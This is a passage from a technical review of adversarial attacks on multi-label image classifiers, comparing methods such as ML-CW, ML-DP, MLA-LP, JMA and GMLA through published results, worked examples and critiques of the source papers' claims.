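Song and colleagues took an Inception v3 network pre-trained on ImageNet, replaced its softmax with sigmoids and retrained it separately on VOC 2007 and VOC 2012. Their loss, used in place of cross-entropy, rewarded the network for scoring present labels above absent ones within a picture, and for scoring pictures with a label above pictures without it. The resulting Hamming loss was 0.050 on VOC 2007 and 0.049 on VOC 2012, or about one wrong label per picture. The attacks used only pictures for which the classifier got all 20 labels right.

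In the "random" case, each of 1,000 pictures had two target labels, one present and one absent, and the other 18 labels were protected. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, so 2.55 is 1% of the range. The other columns are Hamming losses, which give the percentage of target labels that failed to flip and the percentage of protected labels that changed. ML-DP, the multi-label version of DeepFool, solves a linear approximation for all the labels together.

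| Method | Distortion, 2007 | Targets unmet | Protected changed | Distortion, 2012 | Targets unmet | Protected changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.93 | 90.5% | 0.6% | 5.94 | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| FGM | 5.87 | 91.0% | 1.8% | 5.89 | 89.0% | 0.8% |
| ML-CW | 2.45 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.39 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| ML-DP | 11.07 | 71.5% | 0.8% | 10.22 | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| Rank I | 3.21 | 19.0% | 4.2% | 4.16 | 20.1% | 3.3% |
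| Rank II | 5.22 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.39 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

ML-CW and Rank II did best. On VOC 2007, Rank II flipped every target label and changed an average of 0.1 protected labels per picture, so at least 90% of the pictures ended with all 20 labels as the attacker wanted. By the same calculation, ML-CW achieved this on at least 83% of pictures, with less than half of Rank II's distortion. Song and colleagues capped distortion to make the comparison fair, but the methods used very different amounts below the cap. ML-DP produced the largest perturbations and still missed most of its targets. Song and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying many linear constraints together.

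In the "extreme" case, again with 1,000 pictures, all 20 labels were targets and none were protected.

| Method | Distortion, 2007 | Targets unmet | Distortion, 2012 | Targets unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.84 | 94.3% | 9.84 | 94.2% |
| FGM | 8.19 | 94.4% | 8.31 | 94.6% |
| ML-CW | 9.19 | 55.1% | 9.97 | 5.2% |
| ML-DP | 19.23 | 91.6% | 20.54 | 91.2% |
| Rank I | 3.91 | 84.5% | 2.88 | 89.7% |
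| Rank II | 6.29 | 87.6% | 4.83 | 90.3% |

The ranking attacks largely did what their loss requires, even though they appear to fail here. On VOC 2012, Rank I left fewer than 1% of the label pairs in the wrong order, but most of the labels it was supposed to turn on never reached a score of 0.5. A typical picture has one or two present labels and 18 or 19 absent ones with low scores, so lowering the present labels' scores below the rest reverses the ranking without turning any absent label on.

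Song and colleagues attribute Rank II's slightly worse result to its additional ranking constraints. But in their formulas, those constraints compare target labels with protected ones, and this case has no protected labels. The two attacks should then have the same loss, so the differences in their results must come from something the paper does not describe.

The last test ran only the three best methods on VOC 2007, with 100 pictures per task. One task was to remove "person", the most common label, from pictures that had at least one other label. The other was to add "sheep", the rarest. Each task protected the other 19 labels.

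| Method | Distortion, remove "person" | Target unmet | Protected changed | Distortion, add "sheep" | Target unmet | Protected changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 1.57 | 7% | 0.3% | 1.93 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Rank I | 0.14 | 98% | 1.2% | 3.04 | 83% | 0.4% |
| Rank II | 5.21 | 0% | 0.0% | 3.49 | 15% | 1.8% |

Rank I behaved as expected from the three-label example. It needed almost no distortion to place "person" below the other present labels, but "person" was still predicted in 98 of 100 pictures. Rank II removed "person" every time but failed to add "sheep" in 15% of the pictures. Song and colleagues point out that even the top-ranked label can score below 0.5 if there are few other present labels for it to outrank. About one protected label changed for every three pictures, which fits this explanation because the attack could have lowered a present label instead of raising "sheep"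 above it.

ML-CW was reliable on both tasks, but the probabilities of its target labels clustered around 0.5 because the hinge loss falls to zero there. Small later changes to the image could therefore undo the attack more easily than if the probabilities were far past the threshold.

### The unexplained gap between 55% and 5%

When all 20 labels had to flip, ML-CW left 55% of the targets unmet on VOC 2007 but only 5% on VOC 2012. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The datasets have the same 20 labels, the classifiers were about equally accurate, and the distortions were similar. The attack also left 14% of the label pairs in the wrong order on VOC 2007, compared with 1% on VOC 2012, so many of the VOC 2007 scores were far from where the attacker wanted them.

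One possible cause is saturation. ML-CW applies its hinge to probabilities, and the sigmoid's slope at a probability of 0.001 is only about 0.001. If the VOC 2007 classifier gave absent labels much lower scores, ML-CW's gradients would have been much smaller. Song and colleagues do not report those scores, so this is a guess.

A later experiment suggests that the classifiers differed. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Inception classifier and retrained it on both datasets. They tried to turn on as many labels as possible, which means flipping every label except the few already present. With at least 17 of the 20 labels required, ML-CW succeeded on 66% of the VOC 2007 pictures and 97% of the VOC 2012 pictures. The gap was wider for PGD, at 0% and 84%, and for MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum from earlier gradients,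 at 16% and 99.6%. All three attacks succeeded less often on the VOC 2007 version, so a peculiarity of ML-CW could not explain the difference. But with all 20 labels required, the ML-CW results were nearly equal, at 45% and 42%, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern either.

### Why the one-step attacks failed

Song and colleagues attribute the failure of FGSM and FGM to their poor ability to handle multiple labels. They tried values of ε up to 10 and kept the best, but changing ε only changes the distance moved along a single direction. The attack succeeds only if some point on that line gives the intended answer for all 20 labels, and in the street photograph no point did so for even three.

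Conflict between labels can't be the whole explanation, though. In the street example a protected label flips, but in the random case almost all the protected labels stayed the same and the targets failed to flip. The one-step attacks also did badly in the extreme case, which has no protected labels.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the length of the step matters. They attacked ML-GCN on VOC 2007 with FGSM and with the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, using the same loss to push all 20 labels up. A single step of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, produced two or more labels in only 0.9% of the pictures. The original pictures had an average of 1.3 labels, so more than 0.9% must have started with two or more, and the step probably removed labels that it was supposed to keep. Forty steps of 0.002, which can move a pixel by at most 0.08, turned on all 20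 labels in 98.9% of the pictures. So a much smaller change to the picture could turn on all the labels, but following the first gradient did not lead to it.

A step of 0.3 is very large and may be a bad choice. But FGM, with a far smaller perturbation, produced two labels in 48% of the pictures and five labels in none. A step length in between might still do better.

### Why the penalty weights are hard to set

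An attacker who can take many steps still has to decide how much weight to give each label. The λ in ML-CW multiplies every label's penalty by the same number, so it can't weight one label more than another. Rank II allows up to five λ values, one for each type of ranking error, but Song and colleagues set them all equal "for simplicity".

To raise "night" in the street photograph while holding "rain" and "car" fixed, the attacker has to give "rain" 0.71 times the weight of "night", and "car" 0.21 times. Cross-entropy gives ratios of 0.13 and 0.24, so the attacker would have to multiply the penalty for "rain" by 5.7 and slightly reduce the one for "car". These factors hold only for this picture and these targets, and they change as the perturbation grows. Fixed weights that work on one street photograph may therefore turn on "rain" in another.

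Raising the weight on every protected label creates the opposite problem. The gradient conflicts that Mahmood and Elhamifar measured grow stronger with more labels, as the gradient of the protected labels' loss grows. On OpenImages, an attack on one label leaves 9,599 others to protect. If all of them are absent and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.001, their cross-entropy weights add up to 9.6, while the target's weight can never exceed 1. The protected labels' gradients partly cancel because they don't all point the same way, but together they can still outweigh the target's gradient.

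Even when no labels are protected, treating all labels equally can waste a limited budget. Van Thiel attacked all 80 MS-COCO labels of Query2Label at once with MI-FGSM and a budget of 0.02. In one picture, 14 labels ended with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, so the attack used part of its budget to move them without flipping any of them. Cross-entropy gives nearly the same weight to every absent label that is far from its threshold. The hinge loss in ML-CW gives more weight to labels close to 0.5, which helps when only a few can flip but leaves distant labels with little influence on the perturbation.

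### The same attacks on other classifiers

Song and colleagues presented their results at a data mining conference in 2018. Their percentages are for two Inception classifiers trained with an unusual loss. Liu and colleagues also ran the attacks on ML-GCN and got completely different results. The table shows how often each attack turned on all 20 labels.

| Attack | Inception, VOC 2007 | Inception, VOC 2012 | ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | ML-GCN, VOC 2012 |
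|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 53.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.4% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ML-CW | 44.8% | 42.2% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| ML-DP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The VOC 2007 Inception classifier, on which ML-CW had failed for more than half of its targets in 2018, was thus an unusually hard case. ML-GCN was easier to attack even though it was more accurate, with a Hamming loss of 0.022 on VOC 2007 compared with 0.037 for the rebuilt Inception. The 2018 figures cannot show how much distortion a current classifier would withstand, or which attack would work best on it. The newer table doesn't show which attack works best either, because Liu and colleagues report no distortions, and MI-FGSM took 40 steps of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, whereas ML-CW tries to keep its perturbation small.

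Attackers who cannot compute gradients still have difficulty flipping every label. *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that black-box attacks adapted from single-label classifiers were effective for every type of goal tested except this one. When the goal was to hide all the labels in a picture, most of these attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on ML-GCN and more than 30% of the time on the Inception classifier.

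## Solving for all outputs together

An attack that adds up the label penalties follows a single gradient that mixes the effects on "night", "rain" and "car". An attacker can instead compute one gradient per label, treat the network as linear near the image, and solve for a perturbation that meets every label's condition at once. ML-DP, MLA-LP and JMA all work this way. Their results differ widely, mainly because of what each one treats as linear and how much freedom it leaves to labels that already meet their conditions.

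### ML-DP moves every label to its threshold

Song and colleagues built ML-DP on DeepFool, a single-label attack that repeatedly steps to the nearest decision boundary of a linearised classifier. In ML-DP each target or protected label contributes one inequality, and together they read Pᵀr ≤ q. Each column of P is the gradient of one label's probability, with its sign chosen so that moving along it makes the answer worse. The matching entry of q is the room that label has left. It is positive if the answer is already the wanted one and negative if it is not. Song and colleagues then take the step

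Δr = P (PᵀP)⁻¹ q

Multiplying both sides by Pᵀ gives PᵀΔr = q, so the step turns every inequality into an equality. Labels with the wrong answer need to move to their thresholds, but labels with the right answer move there too and lose their whole margin. With two target labels and 18 protected ones, each step pushes all 18 protected labels towards flipping.

In the street photograph, the logits are −3 for "night", −2 for "rain" and +1.2 for "car". Suppose the attacker now wants to turn "night" and "rain" on and leave "car" on. If ML-DP worked on the logits, it would bring all three to 0 with a perturbation of length 3.09. The gradient of "rain" has a weight of −1.11 in that solution. Pushing "night" up would carry "rain" past its threshold, so part of the perturbation pushes "rain" back down, even though the attacker wants it on.

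ML-DP works on probabilities, though, so saturation makes its steps far too long. The straight-line approximation moves a logit z by −sinh z, and the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially. It gives "night" the rise of 10 calculated earlier, instead of 3, and "rain" a rise of 3.6 instead of 2. The first step has a length of 13.0. If the logits themselves change linearly, it leaves "night" at +7.0, "rain" at +1.6 and "car" at −0.3, so "car" is off. The second step would require "night" to fall by about 560. In general, a label whose probability is below about 0.10 or above about 0.90 overshoots its threshold and ends up farther from it than it started. Most absent labels of a good classifier are in that range.

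Real logits do not stay linear over such distances, but the overshoot is consistent with the very large perturbations that ML-DP produced in the 2018 comparison. Song and colleagues warn that the algorithm may not converge, so they cap the number of steps and keep whichever image meets the most conditions. With two target labels, the unchanged image already meets 18 of the 20 conditions. A step has to do at least as well to replace it, which may be why so few protected labels changed in their tests. Liu and colleagues criticise ML-DP for approaching its optimisation problem greedily rather than solving it.

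### MLA-LP limits the largest pixel change

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, kept the inequalities and changed the norm. Their attack, MLA-LP, minimises the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any pixel value. Let ℓ_k be the loss of label k measured against the wanted answer, and τ_k the loss that label would have exactly at its threshold. The attack then solves

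minimise ‖r‖_∞ subject to ∇ℓ_k · r ≤ τ_k − ℓ_k for every label k

The norm is not linear, but the attacker can make the problem linear by adding one variable u, requiring −u ≤ r_i ≤ u for every pixel value, and minimising u. A standard solver can then find the exact optimum. However, the problem is large. A 224 × 224 colour picture gives 150,529 unknowns and 301,056 bounds, plus one condition per label, and the attack has to solve the problem again after each update.

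Because MLA-LP works with losses, its approximation errs in the opposite direction from ML-DP's. Cross-entropy curves upwards, so a straight line from the current point underestimates the loss. In the street photograph, with cross-entropy as the loss, "night" needs to rise by only 2.47 under this approximation instead of 3, and "car" can fall by 1.86 instead of 1.2. The first solution may therefore miss the target, but it does not greatly overshoot it.

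A linear program can also have no solution. If pixel changes are unlimited, this happens only when some gradients are linear combinations of others, as in the earlier case of "night" and "dark". Limiting the changes makes it much more likely. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, a logit can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, and some targets need a larger change. It may also be possible to change either of two labels alone but not both together. A summed loss would still give a compromise in these cases, whereas the linear program gives no result. However, Su, Wu and Zhu argue in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* that attacks on top-k classifiers suffer from treating all constraints alike, particularly when no ideal solution exists.

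Zhou and colleagues report success comparable to earlier attacks, with significantly smaller distortions. Tondi and colleagues point out that those tests changed only one label per picture. MLA-LP succeeds much less often when it has to change more labels. When Liu and colleagues used it to turn on as many labels as possible for ML-GCN on VOC 2007, it turned on at least two in 67% of 200 pictures, at least three in 22.5% and at least five in 0.5%, and it never reached nine. Van Thiel compared attacks on 80 labels in a street picture, where MLA-LP flipped 12, ML-DP flipped eight and ML-CW flipped 78.

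### JMA looks for the cheapest set of logits

An attacker gets the intended output from any set of logits that fall on the right side of their thresholds. The Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (JMA) of Tondi and colleagues looks for the set that requires the smallest change to the pixels.

It starts by supposing that the attacker has already chosen the changes d in the logits. The minimum-perturbation formula then gives the cheapest way to produce them, at a squared length of

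dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d

Statisticians call the square root of such an expression a Mahalanobis distance. They normally use it to measure how far a point lies from the average of some data, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary more. Here J Jᵀ replaces the data's covariance, so a change in the logits counts as small if a small change to the pixels can produce it.

The attack can now choose d. Let s_k be +1 if the attacker wants label k on and −1 if off. JMA minimises half the squared distance, subject to one condition per label:

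minimise ½ dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d subject to s_k (z_k + d_k) ≥ 0 for every k

The table compares three sets of final logits for the street photograph, all of which reach the target. The fifth column gives their ordinary distance from the original logits, and the last column gives the length of the perturbation.

| Final logits | night | rain | car | Distance in logits | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
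| "Night" and "rain" at threshold, "car" held exactly | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| All three at threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.80 | 3.09 |
| Cheapest for the pixels | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 4.02 | 3.02 |

The first row is the nearest acceptable point in logits but needs the longest pixel perturbation, while the last row is the farthest in logits and needs the shortest. Raising "night" lowers "car" and raises "rain", so an attacker can use a shorter perturbation by letting both change as far as the target allows. Bringing "night" alone to its threshold took a perturbation of length 3.00, so keeping "car" from flipping adds only 0.02.

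The same method also solves the earlier version of the task, in which "rain" had to stay off. Holding the other two scores fixed took a perturbation of length 5.29. If those scores only have to stay on the same side of their thresholds, the minimum length is 3.09, with all three logits at their thresholds. ML-DP also moves every logit to its threshold, which happens to be right for this target.

### From the dual problem to non-negative weights

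Tondi and colleagues do not solve for d directly. They use Wolfe duality, a theorem that replaces a minimisation under constraints with a second problem that has one unknown weight λ_k per constraint. In the solution, the perturbation is a weighted sum of the label gradients,

δ = Σ_k s_k λ_k g_k

and the weights minimise

½ ‖Σ_k s_k λ_k g_k‖² + Σ_k s_k z_k λ_k subject to λ_k ≥ 0

The first term penalises long perturbations. In the second term, s_k z_k is negative for a label that is still wrong, which rewards giving it weight, and positive for a label that is already right. This is a non-negative least squares problem, a standard type with fast solvers. JMA's solver adjusts one weight at a time. It sets each weight to the value that brings its label exactly to the threshold, given the other weights, or to zero if that value would be negative.

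On the street photograph, the solver first gives "night" a weight of 3. This also brings "rain" to +0.4, so the weight on "rain" stays at zero. "Car" has fallen to −0.3 and gets a weight of 0.3, which pulls "night" down by 0.15. On the second pass, the weight on "night" therefore rises to 3.15 and the weight on "car" to 0.375. They settle at 3.2 and 0.4, with "rain" still at zero. Because no weight can be negative, the attack never pushes against a label it is meant to turn on.

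The general version of JMA compares the target output with every other possible output. For 20 labels, this would mean more than a million constraints, but 20 are enough because each label has its own threshold.

If the full perturbation misses the target on a real network, JMA takes a short step and recomputes the Jacobian. The size of that step is the attack's main setting. JMA has no perturbation budget, so the perturbation can grow large when the target is hard to reach.

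### Results by number of labels changed

Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with four other attacks, including SemA-ML, Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack, which tries to keep the labels consistent in meaning. The first table shows results for an Inception v3 classifier on VOC 2012. Distortion is again the root mean square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Tondi and colleagues list a "mean square error" on a scale of 0 to 1 and print a formula for its square root, but their step sizes fit only if the listed numbers are mean squares. The table therefore gives the square roots of those numbers, rescaled to 0 to 255. Distortion, updates and time are averages over successful attacks.

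| Labels changed | Attack | Success | Distortion | Updates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | JMA, step 0.1 | 100% | 0.41 | 18 | 15 |
| | ML-CW | 100% | 0.64 | 181 | 470 |
| | LOTS | 66% | 0.73 | 437 | 268 |
| | MLA-LP | 58% | 0.70 | 50 | 1,361 |
| | SemA-ML | 12% | 2.28 | 30 | 7 |
| 5 | JMA, step 0.2 | 95% | 1.40 | 88 | 79 |
| | ML-CW | 90% | 1.37 | 113 | 420 |
| | MLA-LP | 0% | – | – | – |
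| | SemA-ML | 0% | – | – | – |
| 10 | JMA, step 0.1 | 56% | 1.67 | 312 | 397 |
| | JMA, step 0.5 | 88% | 4.19 | 245 | 278 |
| | ML-CW | 72% | 1.49 | 776 | 2,184 |
| | MLA-LP | 0% | – | – | – |
| | SemA-ML | 0% | – | – | – |
| 20 | JMA, step 0.5 | 26% | 8.46 | 1,484 | 1,677 |
| | ML-CW | 0% | – | – | – |

The times are a better basis for comparing JMA and ML-CW than the update counts. JMA needs a separate gradient for each label at every update, while ML-CW needs only one for its summed loss. ML-CW also repeats its whole search for several values of λ, and the table counts only the updates from the last search.

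For two labels, Tondi and colleagues describe JMA as having lower distortion than ML-CW and being about 64 times faster, but these two advantages come from different settings. The run that was 64 times faster used a step of 0.5 and had a distortion of 0.85, which is higher than ML-CW's. With a step of 0.1, JMA has lower distortion than ML-CW and is still about 30 times faster.

Whether JMA is "nearly optimal", as described, also depends on the step size. The formula is optimal for a linear network, but on a real one the distortion varied with the step. For two labels, the fastest setting, a step of 1, took about six seconds and produced a distortion of 1.46. The slowest, a step of 0.05, took 26 seconds and produced a distortion of 0.38, about a quarter as large.

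JMA did better still on newer networks. The next table shows results for changing ten labels, out of 20 in VOC 2012, 80 in MS-COCO and 81 in NUS-WIDE. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers, and the CLIP classifiers add a small network on top of CLIP's features. The ML-CW figures come from its most successful setting. MLA-LP and SemA-ML never reached the full target in these tests.

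| Classifier and dataset | JMA success | Distortion | Updates | Seconds | ML-CW success | Distortion | Updates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, VOC 2012 | 100% | 3.95 | 167 | 15 | 59% | 85 | 1,109 | 1,154 |
| ViT-B/16, VOC 2012 | 100% | 3.23 | 127 | 20 | 74% | 60 | 359 | 3,230 |
| CLIP, VOC 2012 | 100% | 0.61 | 41 | 6 | unclear | – | – | – |
| Swin-B, MS-COCO | 100% | 0.79 | 39 | 52 | 0% | – | – | – |
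| CLIP, MS-COCO | 100% | 1.11 | 163 | 110 | 21% | 5.9 | 321 | 1,378 |
| CLIP, NUS-WIDE | 100% | 0.71 | 60 | 35 | 0% | – | – | – |

The ML-CW entry for CLIP on VOC 2012 is unclear because Tondi and colleagues print identical results for CLIP and ViT-B/16 in all four settings, except for the times. One set is probably a copying error, more likely the CLIP set. ML-CW succeeded on 14% of pictures for CLIP with about two labels to change, so a success rate of 51% to 74% with ten labels to change would be odd.

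### Were ten labels really out of reach for other attacks?

Tondi and colleagues claim that JMA can change up to ten of 20 labels, "a capability which is out of reach of the algorithms proposed so far". They kept the claim in the journal version of September 2025. Their own results on Inception v3 contradict it, since ML-CW changed ten labels as intended in 72% of the pictures.

ML-CW was also still improving when they stopped raising the limit on updates. Its success on ten labels rose from 30% with a limit of 1,000 to 48% with 2,000, 58% with 3,000 and 72% with 5,000. At similar distortion it did better than JMA, which reached 56% with a step of 0.1. JMA overtook it only with a step of 0.5, at nearly three times the distortion. Tondi and colleagues suggest that the additional pictures JMA attacked needed stronger perturbations. That may explain part of the difference, but the larger step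 could account for nearly all of the increase. Raising the step from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied the distortion by 2.5 on Inception v3, and by almost as much, 2.4, on the CLIP classifier, where both settings succeeded on every picture and so there were no additional ones.

The comparison also leaves out PGD and similar methods, on the grounds that they would need a suitable loss function to attack a multi-label classifier. A sum of cross-entropy terms is such a loss. Liu and colleagues used it to attack ML-GCN, and both PGD and MI-FGSM turned on all 20 labels in every VOC picture they tried. Turning on every label is only one target, and perhaps an easy one if the outputs rise together, so this result does not show that PGD could make ten randomly chosen changes. Still, the comparison may be missing the strongest competing attacks.

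ML-CW probably did badly on the newer networks because its step size or λ didn't suit them, rather than because the problem is hard. Its distortion of 85 is a third of the pixel range, even though its loss penalises distortion. On MS-COCO with Swin-B, 76% to 80% of the labels matched the target after the attack. Only ten of the 80 labels had to change, so the unmodified image would have scored close to 88%. ML-CW also scored lower than the unmodified image would have on NUS-WIDE.

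Tondi and colleagues limited MLA-LP to 100 updates on the multi-label tasks, which is understandable because the method is slow. They also set a limit of one hour per image, but some of ML-CW's average times are well above an hour, so they cannot have applied that limit to every run.

Random changes put SemA-ML at a different disadvantage, because they can switch on "car" and leave "vehicle" off, the sort of result it is designed to avoid. Tondi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on NUS-WIDE with label combinations taken from the dataset, which required an average of 4.4 changes per picture. SemA-ML succeeded on 20% of the pictures with a distortion of 2.2, and JMA succeeded on all of them with a distortion of 0.34. When the goal was to remove every label, SemA-ML succeeded on 48% and JMA again on 100%. SemA-ML was slightly faster in both cases, taking four to five seconds per picture,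 while this setting of JMA took six to nine.

JMA's speed advantage is well supported, because it holds on every network tested and is often a factor of ten or more. Its success on random ten-label targets is also well supported. It is still unclear how much better JMA is than a well-tuned iterative attack with the same distortion limit.

### Output codes make a single class depend on many outputs

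The same difficulty arises in some single-label classifiers. In a classifier with error-correcting output codes (ECOC), each class has a codeword, a list of +1s and −1s, and the network has one output per position. A tanh function maps each logit to a value between −1 and 1. For each class, the classifier multiplies the outputs by the codeword, position by position, and adds up the products. It picks the class with the highest total.

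This defence depends on it being hard for an attacker to move many outputs together. It uses Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in half of their positions, so with 16 outputs, any two classes differ in eight. If the outputs match the original class exactly, its total is 16 and the target class's total is 0. Flipping one of those eight outputs lowers the first total by 2 and raises the second by 2, so the attacker has to flip at least five. With 32 outputs, the attacker has to flip at least nine. The defence also uses partly separate networks for different positions, which weakens the coupling. The reported success rate of the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 29%.

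Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, showed that much of this protection came from using an unsuitable attack. They had noticed that weak coupling lets an attacker change one output while the others barely move. Their attack therefore pushes whichever output is currently furthest from the wanted value, and goes on to the next when another falls behind. In simplified form it minimises

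‖δ‖ − λ · min( min_i t_i z_i, c )

where t_i is the wanted sign of output i and c is a confidence margin. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack also works on multi-label classifiers. On the street photograph, and ignoring the term for the perturbation's size, small steps would first raise "night". After a length of 2.8 "car" would have fallen to the same level, −0.2, and the attack would alternate between the two. It would arrive at weights of 3.2 and 0.4, the same perturbation that JMA finds. On other pictures the two can differ, because pushing the worst output first does not in general minimise the total length.

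Zhang and colleagues tested 300 pictures from each of three datasets, with a random target class for each picture. The middle column shows results for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that they adapted to the codeword totals, and the last column shows results for the original attack on an ordinary softmax network.

| Dataset | Outputs in the code | New attack on ECOC | Carlini–Wagner on ECOC | Carlini–Wagner on softmax |
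|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32 | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| MNIST | 16 | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78% |

The longer code slowed Carlini–Wagner down but gave little protection against an attack that handles the outputs separately. It made the new attack somewhat harder on traffic signs, where the distortion needed was 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the softmax network.

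ECOC classifiers were also supposed to make adversarial images easy to spot by giving them low probabilities. Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage by raising the margin c from 0 to 5. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the target class rose from 0.55 to 0.99, above the 0.91 average for the true class of clean images. The attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 83%, and the distortion rose from 3.0 to 4.3.

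JMA only requires the target class's total to be at least as high as every other class's, so it does not have to reproduce the target codeword. Among the outputs that meet this condition, it looks for those that require the smallest change to the image. On traffic signs it succeeded on 98% of pictures in about nine seconds each. In the same comparison, the attack of Zhang and colleagues reached 93% and took about 39 minutes, while ML-CW, which treats every output as a separate label, reached 78%.

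### Choosing labels that are easy to change together

All of these attacks take the target labels as given. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that chooses them. For a targeted attack, it builds a matrix of label correlations from cosine distances and picks the label that correlates most strongly with the one under attack. For an untargeted attack, it picks the label with the lowest confidence. Ma and colleagues report that the method is efficient and has a high success rate.

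The untargeted rule makes sense because a label with low confidence tends to be close to its threshold. Van Thiel's measurements on four combinations of model and dataset moderately support this. The more confident the classifier was about a present label, the less often an attack could turn that label off, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.54. The length of the label's gradient also matters, and confidence does not capture it.

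Even when correlated labels also have strongly coupled gradients, the effort saved by the targeted rule depends on the direction of the changes. In the street photograph, "night" and "rain" are easy to turn on together but hard to move in opposite directions. Picking the most strongly correlated label would therefore help an attacker who wants to add or remove both labels, but hinder an attacker who wants to replace one with the other.

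## Keeping the other labels fixed and consistent

An attacker who turns off the label "vehicle" in a photograph of a car can still be caught, because the classifier now outputs "car" without "vehicle". To avoid such contradictions, Mahmood and Elhamifar designed the Generalized Multi-Label Attack (GMLA), which Tondi and colleagues tested under the name SemA-ML. GMLA identifies which related labels must change along with the target labels, then changes both sets together while trying to leave the remaining labels unchanged.

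### Two simple attacks with opposite faults

Mahmood and Elhamifar start from two attacks that don't use any relations between labels. The first, MLA-U, looks for a perturbation within the budget that raises the cross-entropy loss on the target labels as far as possible. All other labels are free. The second, MLA-C, protects all the other labels by adding their loss as a second term:

minimise −L_A(x + r) + L_B(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

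Here L_A is the summed loss of the target labels and L_B that of the protected labels, both measured against the classifier's original answers.

MLA-U caused the side effects counted earlier, flipping one or two unrelated labels on the smaller datasets and about 45 on OpenImages. MLA-C reduces these side effects, but it also protects labels that ought to change. In one example, both attacks targeted "boat" in a picture that the classifier had also labeled "craft" and "vehicle". MLA-C turned off only "boat", while MLA-U turned off "boat" and "craft" but left "vehicle" on, so neither output made sense.

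The two terms of MLA-C can also work against each other. Suppose the attacker wants to change only "night" in the street photograph, where the logits are −3 for "night", −2 for "rain" and +1.2 for "car". The loss compares each label with its original answer, so a label predicted with high confidence gets little weight, even if it is the target. "Night" starts with a weight of only 0.047, while "rain" and "car" keep their earlier weights of 0.12 and 0.23. Raising "night" also raises "rain" and lowers "car", so protecting those two labels pushes "night" down. They outweigh the target, so the first MLA-C step lowers the logit of "night". Minimising the loss against the answer the attacker wants, as multi-label FGSM does, would raise it.

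A bad first step doesn't necessarily ruin the attack, because the protected labels lose weight as the classifier's confidence in them rises. On PASCAL VOC, MLA-C still flipped the target label in almost every image. But when there are thousands of protected labels, their combined weight against the target is far greater.

### How strongly the two goals conflict

On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar measured the cosine between the gradients of the two MLA-C terms for one, three and five target labels. A cosine of −1 means that attacking the targets and protecting the other labels require exactly opposite steps. The cosines were strongly negative, and most were −0.8 or below, according to the paper's supplement.

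When the attack gradient and the protecting gradient have equal length and a cosine of −0.8, a step along their sum makes only 32% as much progress on the targets as a step of the same length along the attack gradient alone. If the protecting gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the attack gradient, the sum moves the targets the wrong way. The attacker could instead remove the part of the attack gradient that lies along the protecting gradient and follow what is left. That step makes 60% as much progress and, to first order, leaves the protected loss unchanged instead of making the protected labels more certain than they already were.

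GMLA uses this projection. When Mahmood and Elhamifar repeated the measurement with it, the correlations were much less negative, and they suggest that this explains the attack's success.

### Finding the labels that must change together

Before GMLA computes any gradient, it expands the list of target labels. This requires a knowledge graph in which each broader label, such as "vehicle", is the parent of narrower ones.

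For VOC and NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar built the graph from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each meaning to broader and narrower ones. They matched each label to a WordNet meaning and added its broader categories as new labels. If a label had several possible parents, they kept the one closest in meaning, so the graph is a tree. They also removed categories with only one parent and one child. This process expanded the 20 VOC labels to 35, and they trained their VOC classifiers to predict all 35. For OpenImages, they used the official hierarchy, which covers only 600 of the 9,600 labels.

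Matching labels to WordNet entries by hand takes care, because a word such as "crane" has several meanings. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) counts this manual mapping as a drawback of WordNet and uses language models to measure how close two labels are in meaning. However, a similarity score does not show which label is broader, and GMLA requires this information.

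With the graph in place, the search works outwards from each target label that the attacker wants to turn off:

- Going down the tree, it turns off every narrower label that is on, unless that label has another parent that is still on.
- Going up, it turns off every broader label that is on, unless that label has another child that is still on.

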